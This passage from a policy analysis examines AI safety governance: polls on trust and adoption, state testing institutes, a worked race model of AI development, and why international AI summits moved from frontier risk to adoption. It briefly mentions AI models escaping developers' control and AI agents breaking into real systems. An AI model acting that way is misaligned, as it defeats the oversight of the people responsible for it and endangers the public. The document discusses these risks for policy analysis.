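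However, these polls measure stated intentions, and people are poor judges of what they would do under a law that does not exist. It is also easy to agree that strong rules sound reassuring. A better test would compare actual use before and after a rule takes effect, in places with and without the rule, as the GDPR researchers did with investment.

Using AI may also build trust in it. Edelman's *Familiarity Breeds Trust in AI*, a poll from autumn 2025, found that people who use AI more also trust it more, and that people who trust it adopt it faster. Trust ranged from 87% in China and 67% in Brazil to 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Germany, which was covered by the EU's AI Act, was only slightly more trusting than the United States. Singapore has no general AI law but much higher use of generative AI than the United States.

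People can also trust a government that regulates lightly. In India, where the government had chosen to avoid prescriptive rules, 89% of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, the highest share among the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025). Across all 25, a median of 55% had at least some trust and 32% did not.

Trust in AI probably helps adoption, and a serious accident could set it back for years, but there is little evidence that any particular safety law has increased adoption. The argument that safety rules increase adoption by building trust also suits product rules better than duties on frontier AI developers. Hospital patients and job applicants are directly affected by the products used on them, but few people decide whether to use a chatbot based on whether its developer has tested whether it can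 help make biological weapons.

### Safety as a national speciality

State testing is cheap. Britain's institute costs very little compared with the private data-centre investment that ministers have announced, and no start-up had to hire a lawyer because of it. These costs are so small that they give almost no support to the claim that testing makes a country less competitive.

Evidence that safety work makes a country richer is harder to find. Testing has attracted scientists to Britain and led to partnerships with the leading American companies. But the members of the Network publish their methods for anyone to use, so a country that specialises in testing gains more influence than income. That influence is also limited, since British customers lost access to Fable 5 in June even though the institute had worked on the model's safeguards.

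Singapore probably has the best economic case for specialising in AI safety, because foreign companies already pay to be in a place they trust. Britain and the EU may find it harder to be "safe AI champions", since their developers sell few of the models they would be checking. RUSI's article compares the opportunity with civil nuclear power. Governments in that field began by sharing technical knowledge, notably at a conference in Geneva in 1955, and this helped them set up an international forum during the Cold War. The benefit there was diplomatic, so a government that hopes for export earnings may be disappointed and lose interest.

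### A model of racing

The argument that rules are futile assumes that countries are in a race where precautions slow them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of such a race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

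A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader chooses safety s, which leaves the follower with two options:

- It can let the leader win. The AI works with probability s, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
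- It can overtake. To close the gap it has to choose a safety level just below s − d, so it expects just under s − d.

The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses s = d/e, or s = 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and their overall result confirms it. For n teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, where μ is less than e, they calculate the chance of disaster as 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(n + 1), and using that as d in 1 − d/e gives their expression. The formula is slightly optimistic because, if both teams choose at the same moment, any safety level between d and d/e is stable, and the paper's answer is the safest of them.

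If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 0.6. If enmity rises to 1, it chooses safety of 0.2, and the risk rises to 0.8. The direction of these changes matters more than the exact numbers, because nobody can measure a country's lead in units of safety.

If a secondary power catches up until it is only 0.1 behind the leader, the risk rises to 0.8 with enmity of 0.5 and to 0.9 with enmity of 1. This happens even if the newcomer is not reckless, because the leader cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. But when everyone knows the standings, a country in third place has no effect on the risk, since only the gap between the first two matters. Nearly all secondary powers are third or lower. In the model they have no reason to cut safety, because doing so would neither win them the race nor change its danger.

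The paper assumes that all teams are equally hostile. If enmity differs, each rival limits the leader's safety to d/e, its distance behind divided by its enmity, and the lowest limit applies. A hostile rival 0.2 behind, with enmity of 1, limits the leader to a safety level of 0.2. A friendly one only 0.1 behind, with enmity of 0.1, would allow total safety. So a Canadian or British company that caught up with the Americans would add much less danger than a hostile one, provided the countries stayed friendly, which cutting off allies' access to models would make less likely.

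### Where the model fits states badly

Most secondary powers want investment, jobs and wide adoption of AI, and are not trying to build the first powerful AI. Competition for these benefits has no end point, and South Korea's official goal implies that third place is worth having.

Companies, not governments, choose safety levels directly, and several of the closest rivals are American companies under the same government. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but government testing of a finished AI model may delay its release very little, and work on reliability can improve the product.

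Winning may also be worth less than the model implies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If they are right, losing matters less, enmity should be lower and the leader can take more safety precautions. They conclude that racing is not in any state's interest. But according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), fear of falling behind a rival could lead officials to accept a more than 10% risk of losing control.

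The race happens only once in the model, so teams cannot respond to each other or reach an agreement. Newer models allow for this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race indefinitely if that risk is low, but not if it is high.

The models differ on whether secrecy makes a race safer, which matters for safety institutes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information increases the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread up to 0.5, their formulas give a 50% risk when nobody knows any team's capability and 67% when everybody knows them all. In that model, an institute that published accurate measurements would make the race more dangerous. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows firms to agree to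 slow down, and secrecy makes that agreement harder to keep. The longer a firm can hide a new model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Governments that hope to negotiate should probably prefer the second model, since they cannot rely on a promise they cannot check.

### Leicht's case for national interests

Anton Leicht, the Carnegie researcher who blamed New Delhi's weak results on a lack of leverage, thinks safety advocates in secondary powers should stop trying to influence frontier development. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that the disadvantage of frontier rules is mainly diplomatic, because a country that regulates American developers uses up scarce influence with Washington for the benefit of the whole world.

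He doubts that the rules will work anyway. If a European requirement becomes burdensome, a developer can ask the US administration for help, and the EU fears retaliation. He accepts that the provisions on general-purpose models are the best part of the AI Act and that the safety chapter of the code of practice is effective, but he thinks they add little to California's law. He believes foreign rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, as with the GDPR, and that this period is over.

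He also thinks the attempts do harm. American advocates now have to deny that they want to import European regulation. In Europe, advocates have hesitated to support new computing capacity because it might add another competitor to the race, which makes them look indifferent to their own country's prosperity.

Leicht recommends work on the dangers that secondary powers will face whatever they do about AI development. Criminals and terrorists may target rich populations whose governments have prepared badly, so he recommends defensive technology, perhaps paid for out of Europe's growing military budgets. If AI replaces workers, the profits may go to American companies that European governments cannot easily tax. Countries that feel threatened might even use their place in the chip supply chain to stop AI development, even though this would do them enormous harm. In *What AI Summits Are For*,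 written for the New Delhi summit, Leicht says the summits should help governments improve their national strategies and lead to trade deals, industrial policy and plans for adoption.

Much of this is persuasive, and it would make safety easier to justify to a finance minister. Defences against cyber attacks protect citizens and businesses directly, so a country does not have to wait for the United States or China to act. The race model also partly supports Leicht on computing power. Adding a competitor is a concern if the newcomer is hostile and close to the lead, and Europe is neither.

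He dismisses rules for developers too quickly. The EU's AI Office now has enforcement powers and has begun to use them. His prediction will be tested if the Office orders a developer to do something expensive and Washington objects. His advice also leaves a gap, because better defences do little against a model that escapes its developer's control. Secondary powers would still depend on decisions made in the United States and China for protection from that danger, and someone would have to keep asking both governments to take it seriously.

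## What caused the change: four explanations compared

By late 2026, people who had followed the summits blamed the turn away from focusing on severe harm on four things: industrial policy in countries such as France, Donald Trump's return to office, faults in the safety agenda, and pressure from markets and companies. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they make different predictions about when the agenda changed, who changed the wording and which governments retreated furthest.

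### What the signatories promised

Any explanation has to fit what governments actually signed. The comparison below uses the copies that the UK government, Australia's Department of Industry and the Prime Minister of Canada published, and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). It applies one rule throughout:

- "Yes" means that the signatories committed themselves, with words such as "we plan", "we intend" or "we have affirmed". For the question about harm, it means that they described serious damage from advanced AI.
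- "Partly" means that they raised the subject but left action optional or to somebody else.
- "No" means that they did not raise it.

Leaders and ministers signed separate texts in Seoul, so those texts have separate rows.

| Text | Describes severe harm? | Promises safety testing? | Sets a safety task for the next summit? | Promises investment or adoption? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
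| Seoul leaders' declaration and annex, 2024 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | No | No | Partly |

Some of these entries are debatable. The Bletchley entry for testing is only "partly" because the joint plan appeared in a separate statement by a smaller group. The New Delhi signatories recognised a shared collection of benchmarks, and the platform launched in Paris will support "audit", so a generous reader might change the testing entries for both summits to "partly". Adoption is the main subject of the New Delhi text, but the signatories only "recognize" or "take note of" efforts to encourage it.

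The Seoul ministers made the firmest promises on both adoption and safety in the same document, which counts against the view that talk of growth pushes out talk of safety. Less than nine months later, the Paris signatories kept the interest in deployment but dropped the safety work.

Word counts show a similar pattern. "Risk", including compounds such as "risk-based", appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration and once in the Paris statement. CEPA's *AI Summitry* points out that neither "risk" nor "safety" appears in the New Delhi text. "Adoption", in the sense of taking up AI, appears five times in the New Delhi text, once in the Seoul texts and never in the Bletchley or Paris texts.

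Five texts are a tiny sample, and they miss safety work that moved out of the main summit sessions. Alanoca and Okolo observe that events outside the official programme have become more formal spaces for AI ethics and safety researchers. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) welcomes this splintering, given how divided governments are, and cites a smaller yearly conference on safe AI that Chinese scientists also attend. Some of the apparent retreat may be a move to other meetings.

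### France and the power of the host

The case for industrial policy as the cause rests mostly on France. After spending months planning how to catch up in AI, the French government took over hosting the world's main meeting on AI safety, put a leader of that planning in charge and invited investors. As host, it could largely decide what would be discussed, so it did not have to win an argument about risk.

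Many observers saw Paris this way. Alanoca and Okolo describe a shift towards "the projection of national AI champions", and DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) describes a change of direction in AI policy as a whole. Claire Fernandez of the digital rights group EDRI accused Macron of "a Trumpian show of force", according to Hersey's *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (2025).

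The fullest study of the series, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain why the host's aims mattered so much. It drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, and its 30 contributors, including Yoshua Bengio and two Google DeepMind researchers, finished it before the Paris summit. They noted that the series had no formal structure and chose its hosts ad hoc, and they warned that a host setting the agenda alone might pursue only its own national interests. They also pointed out that the first hosts knew the safety field well and that later hosts might not.

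They recommended a small semi-permanent staff and a "troika" of past, present and future hosts, with an agenda planned several years ahead. Without these arrangements, nobody was responsible for asking France what had happened to the severe-risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had wanted before the Paris summit.

If French priorities caused the change, it should have begun when France took over, regardless of American politics, and it did. France had renamed the summit by July 2024. A note from the French government to other EU governments shows that working groups had been preparing the summit's five themes since June, the month after the Seoul summit and about five months before the US election. Only one of those themes left room for safety. The note is dated 26 November, three weeks after the election, but France had no obvious reason to invent five months of working groups.

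The same note is less useful for judging whether growth was the motive. Economic growth comes first in its list of AI's opportunities, and the organisers planned to showcase "impactful commercial AI use cases". But the three main deliverables they proposed were a platform to help all countries build AI capacity, more sustainable AI, and clearer global governance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) interprets the French themes as an emphasis on access and sharing benefits. RUSI's article on a possible "AI safety winter" suggests a diplomatic motive. It describes Macron as presenting a third way between American and Chinese leadership and treating the summit as AI's version of the UN climate conferences.

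Industrial policy therefore explains the investment announcements well and the statement less well. The note may not show all of France's motives, though, because it went to other EU governments. France was competing with some of them for data centres and was unlikely to tell them that the summit's purpose was to win that competition.

### Did the governments keenest on growth retreat furthest?

The record from 2023 to 2026 doesn't show that the governments that used growth rhetoric the most also weakened their safety policies the most, as we would expect if such rhetoric weakens safety policy.

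South Korea and Singapore pursued growth as openly as any other country, and their position in safety talks grew stronger. Japan had no binding rules to give up. The EU loosened its product rules but kept its obligations for frontier developers, and Canada increased funding for its safety institute.

Britain is a mixed case, since ministers let the promised AI bill slip but enlarged the testing institute.

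France and India, which both hosted summits, fit the prediction best. Yet France set up a body to test models just before its summit, and India's national guidelines list loss of control as a risk. Their retreat from safety is much clearer in the summit texts than in their domestic policy.

This is a rough test. Nearly every government emphasized growth, so there is little variation, and no agreed scale exists for measuring either the rhetoric or the retreat. Comparing countries also cannot show what each would have done without the rhetoric. South Korea, for example, might have set fines large enough to matter.

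### A new government in Washington

Those who blame the United States start from the fact that most frontier developers are American, so an agreement on frontier AI is worth much less without the US government. Other countries also need American chips, investment and military protection, which gives them good reasons to avoid a dispute with Washington over AI.

On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI that Joe Biden had issued just before the Bletchley summit. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. According to the Atlantic Council, the order that Trump signed in its place that month called for fewer burdens on AI development and a closer link between AI strategy, national security and economic competitiveness. Pinsent Masons'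 *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* reports that his administration then asked industry and others for ideas for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance".

Revoking the order mattered abroad because an ally's request for test results from an American company would then go further than American policy. While the order was in force, a British or Canadian minister who made that request was asking for something similar to what the US government already required.

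If the United States caused the change, the agenda should have changed after the US election, or at least after the inauguration. The summit's new name and themes came too early to fit this explanation, but the wording of the safety paragraph may have changed late enough. Hersey saw an early draft of the Paris statement in which the signatories "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final text they only "note" those commitments, and the mention of the work of the Network of safety institutes is gone.

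France's summit had moved away from frontier risk by the summer of 2024, but at some point its drafters still meant to follow up on the earlier promises. They had dropped this plan by 30 January, the date of the draft that Transformer published. Hersey does not date the earlier draft. If it was the version that EU governments discussed on 14 January, the drafters removed the stronger wording between six days before the inauguration and ten days after it.

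American pressure or ordinary bargaining could explain the weaker paragraph. Other late changes only partly matched American preferences. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, found that the drafters had also scaled back their ambitions on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance. The new administration would have liked most of those cuts, but not the greater prominence the drafters gave the UN. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which American officials reportedly disliked, also stayed in the title. This mix makes it less likely that the French were editing to satisfy Washington. Nobody has published the comments that governments sent in, so it is still unclear who asked for the weaker paragraph.

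The New Delhi text suits American preferences much better, and by then other governments had had a year to learn what those were.

The G7 comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same seven countries met in June 2025 and June 2026, with Trump as American president both times. Only the second meeting produced promises on frontier models, so Trump's presence cannot by itself explain why the 2025 text was so thin. American policy had changed between the meetings. Tanner and colleagues describe the federal approach in the summer of 2026 as voluntary and "adoption-first", but also "security-focused", and the US government had just cut off foreign users from two models on security grounds. The change in what the US government wanted therefore seems to have mattered.

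### Faults in the safety agenda

Critics of the Bletchley approach think it was bound to lose support because a few rich countries designed its agenda around disputed forecasts and offered most other governments nothing they wanted.

Jovan Kurbalija makes the fullest version of this case in an article published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. He thinks Paris brought clarity by shifting attention from long-term speculation to jobs, market concentration and the public good. He finds that "safety" and "risk" dominated the language of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, while the Paris signatories emphasised "innovation", "governance" and the "public good". He reads "note", the verb used for the voluntary commitments, as diplomatic language that falls just short of ignoring them.

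In Paris, UN secretary-general António Guterres made the argument about fairness, saying that AI's power "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing nations are "left out in the cold", according to the UN text of his speech. Campaigners made a related complaint after the Seoul summit about who dominated the field of AI safety, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*.

If the critics are right, developing countries should have had other priorities well before 2025. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) is the largest text analysis that bears on this. It covers 327 documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC and 71 from the G20. A language model did a first round of coding. The researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand,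 and mapped how they connected.

All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes, including the digital economy, skills, work, gender equality and climate. Severe harm from frontier AI is not among them. The documents all predate Trump's second term, so his administration did not create these priorities. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, India announced that its summit would shift the conversation towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth. Many governments had been calling for the same emphasis for years.

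The study is limited evidence about the summits, whose declarations it did not analyse. Trade and development bodies naturally write about trade and development, and most of the documents studied come from years when few governments discussed frontier risk. APEC and the G20 also include the United States and several secondary AI powers, so the shared themes are not purely those of poorer countries.

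Narrow membership is a less convincing explanation. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all joined the Seoul ministers' statement, the most explicit of the texts on severe harm, while the smaller leaders' group of ten countries and the EU named no specific harm. Developing countries would evidently sign a strong safety text if it also offered them something and required little of them. The critics have a stronger case with China, which signed at Bletchley and in Paris but not in Seoul. A broader agenda may have helped bring it back, although the Seoul leaders' group consisted mostly of American partners.

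It is also unclear whether the campaigners' objections moved governments. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) credits the gradual opening of the summits with bringing equity and inclusion into the discussion, but finds that civil society and academics still had little meaningful part in it. Hosts who wanted a broader agenda for their own reasons may have found the criticism useful.

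If weak evidence caused the change, governments should have lost interest when scientists were unsure and regained it as the evidence improved. Anne Bouverot said before the Paris summit that there was "no evidence" for catastrophic risks, although the *International AI Safety Report* recorded disagreement among its experts. By February 2026 the second edition had documented more harm, but the New Delhi signatories ignored it that same month. Governments returned to the subject later that year, after AI agents had broken into real systems, so they seem to have responded to incidents rather than reports.

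One reason may be that few officials read the reports closely. Hersey recounts that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told Bengio in Paris that the first full edition was "very, very long" and that she had managed 100 of its 400 pages in Chinese. She is only one reader, and an unusually senior one, so her experience may not be typical.

### DeepSeek, investment and lobbying

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American systems and that anyone could download. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. Proponents of the market explanation argue that these events changed what the governments of secondary AI powers thought they could do. R1 suggested that a follower could catch up, and Stargate suggested that it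 would have to spend heavily to do so. Both events made a summit about restraint look badly timed.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) offers a scholarly version, in which advances in hardware and models, commercial interests and rivalry with China together pushed the summits from safety to action. R1 intensified the rivalry, and the emphasis on innovation in Seoul had already foreshadowed the change. The paper studies AI company executives through critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how powerful people use language. It is good evidence of how those executives talk, but it cannot show that their language or their products changed a government's draft.

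DeepSeek came too late to affect the themes of the Paris summit or the first draft of its statement, which EU governments had already discussed. It could have influenced the speeches, the investment pledges and the last rounds of drafting. Hersey lists it with Stargate and Trump's second term among the talking points that helped the summit. Pinsent Masons suggests that the French and EU packages could be seen as Europe's answer to Stargate.

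R1's release, the Stargate announcement and the revocation of the order came within two days of each other, so dates alone cannot separate their effects on events in late January. Draghi had been urging the EU to invest more since September 2024, which suggests that Stargate mainly influenced the size and timing of the European announcement. DeepSeek's clearest effect was probably to strengthen arguments that governments were already making. Macron could cite it as proof that the race was open, and Washington could cite it as proof that slowing down was too risky.

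Companies also lobbied directly. OpenAI said during the Paris summit that Europe would not get investment in AI infrastructure until it made its rules friendlier to innovation, Hersey reports. Within hours of Ursula von der Leyen's speech, the Commission said it was dropping its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Lobbying may not explain the decision, despite the timing, because the proposal dated from 2022 and had stalled, and the EU had meanwhile extended its product liability law to AI software, as Pinsent Masons notes. Dropping the directive also had little to do with the testing of frontier models.

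Some of the visible lobbying came too late for the summit statement. The G7 countries' technology trade associations published their joint requests on 7 February, the day after the EU's vote on the final text closed (DigitalEurope, *TECH7's key recommendations for the Paris AI Action Summit*, 2025).

If companies had shaped the texts, the texts should contain what companies wanted. The Paris statement fits this explanation poorly. Its signatories called for "avoiding market concentration" and for the protection of consumers and intellectual property, and Kurbalija thinks the big technology companies had little reason to be pleased. The New Delhi declaration fits much better, since its signatories praised "industry-led voluntary measures" and mentioned neither market concentration nor intellectual property. However, India had its own reasons for writing an undemanding text, and most lobbying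 happens in private, so even if companies got what they wanted in a published declaration, that doesn't show they asked for it.
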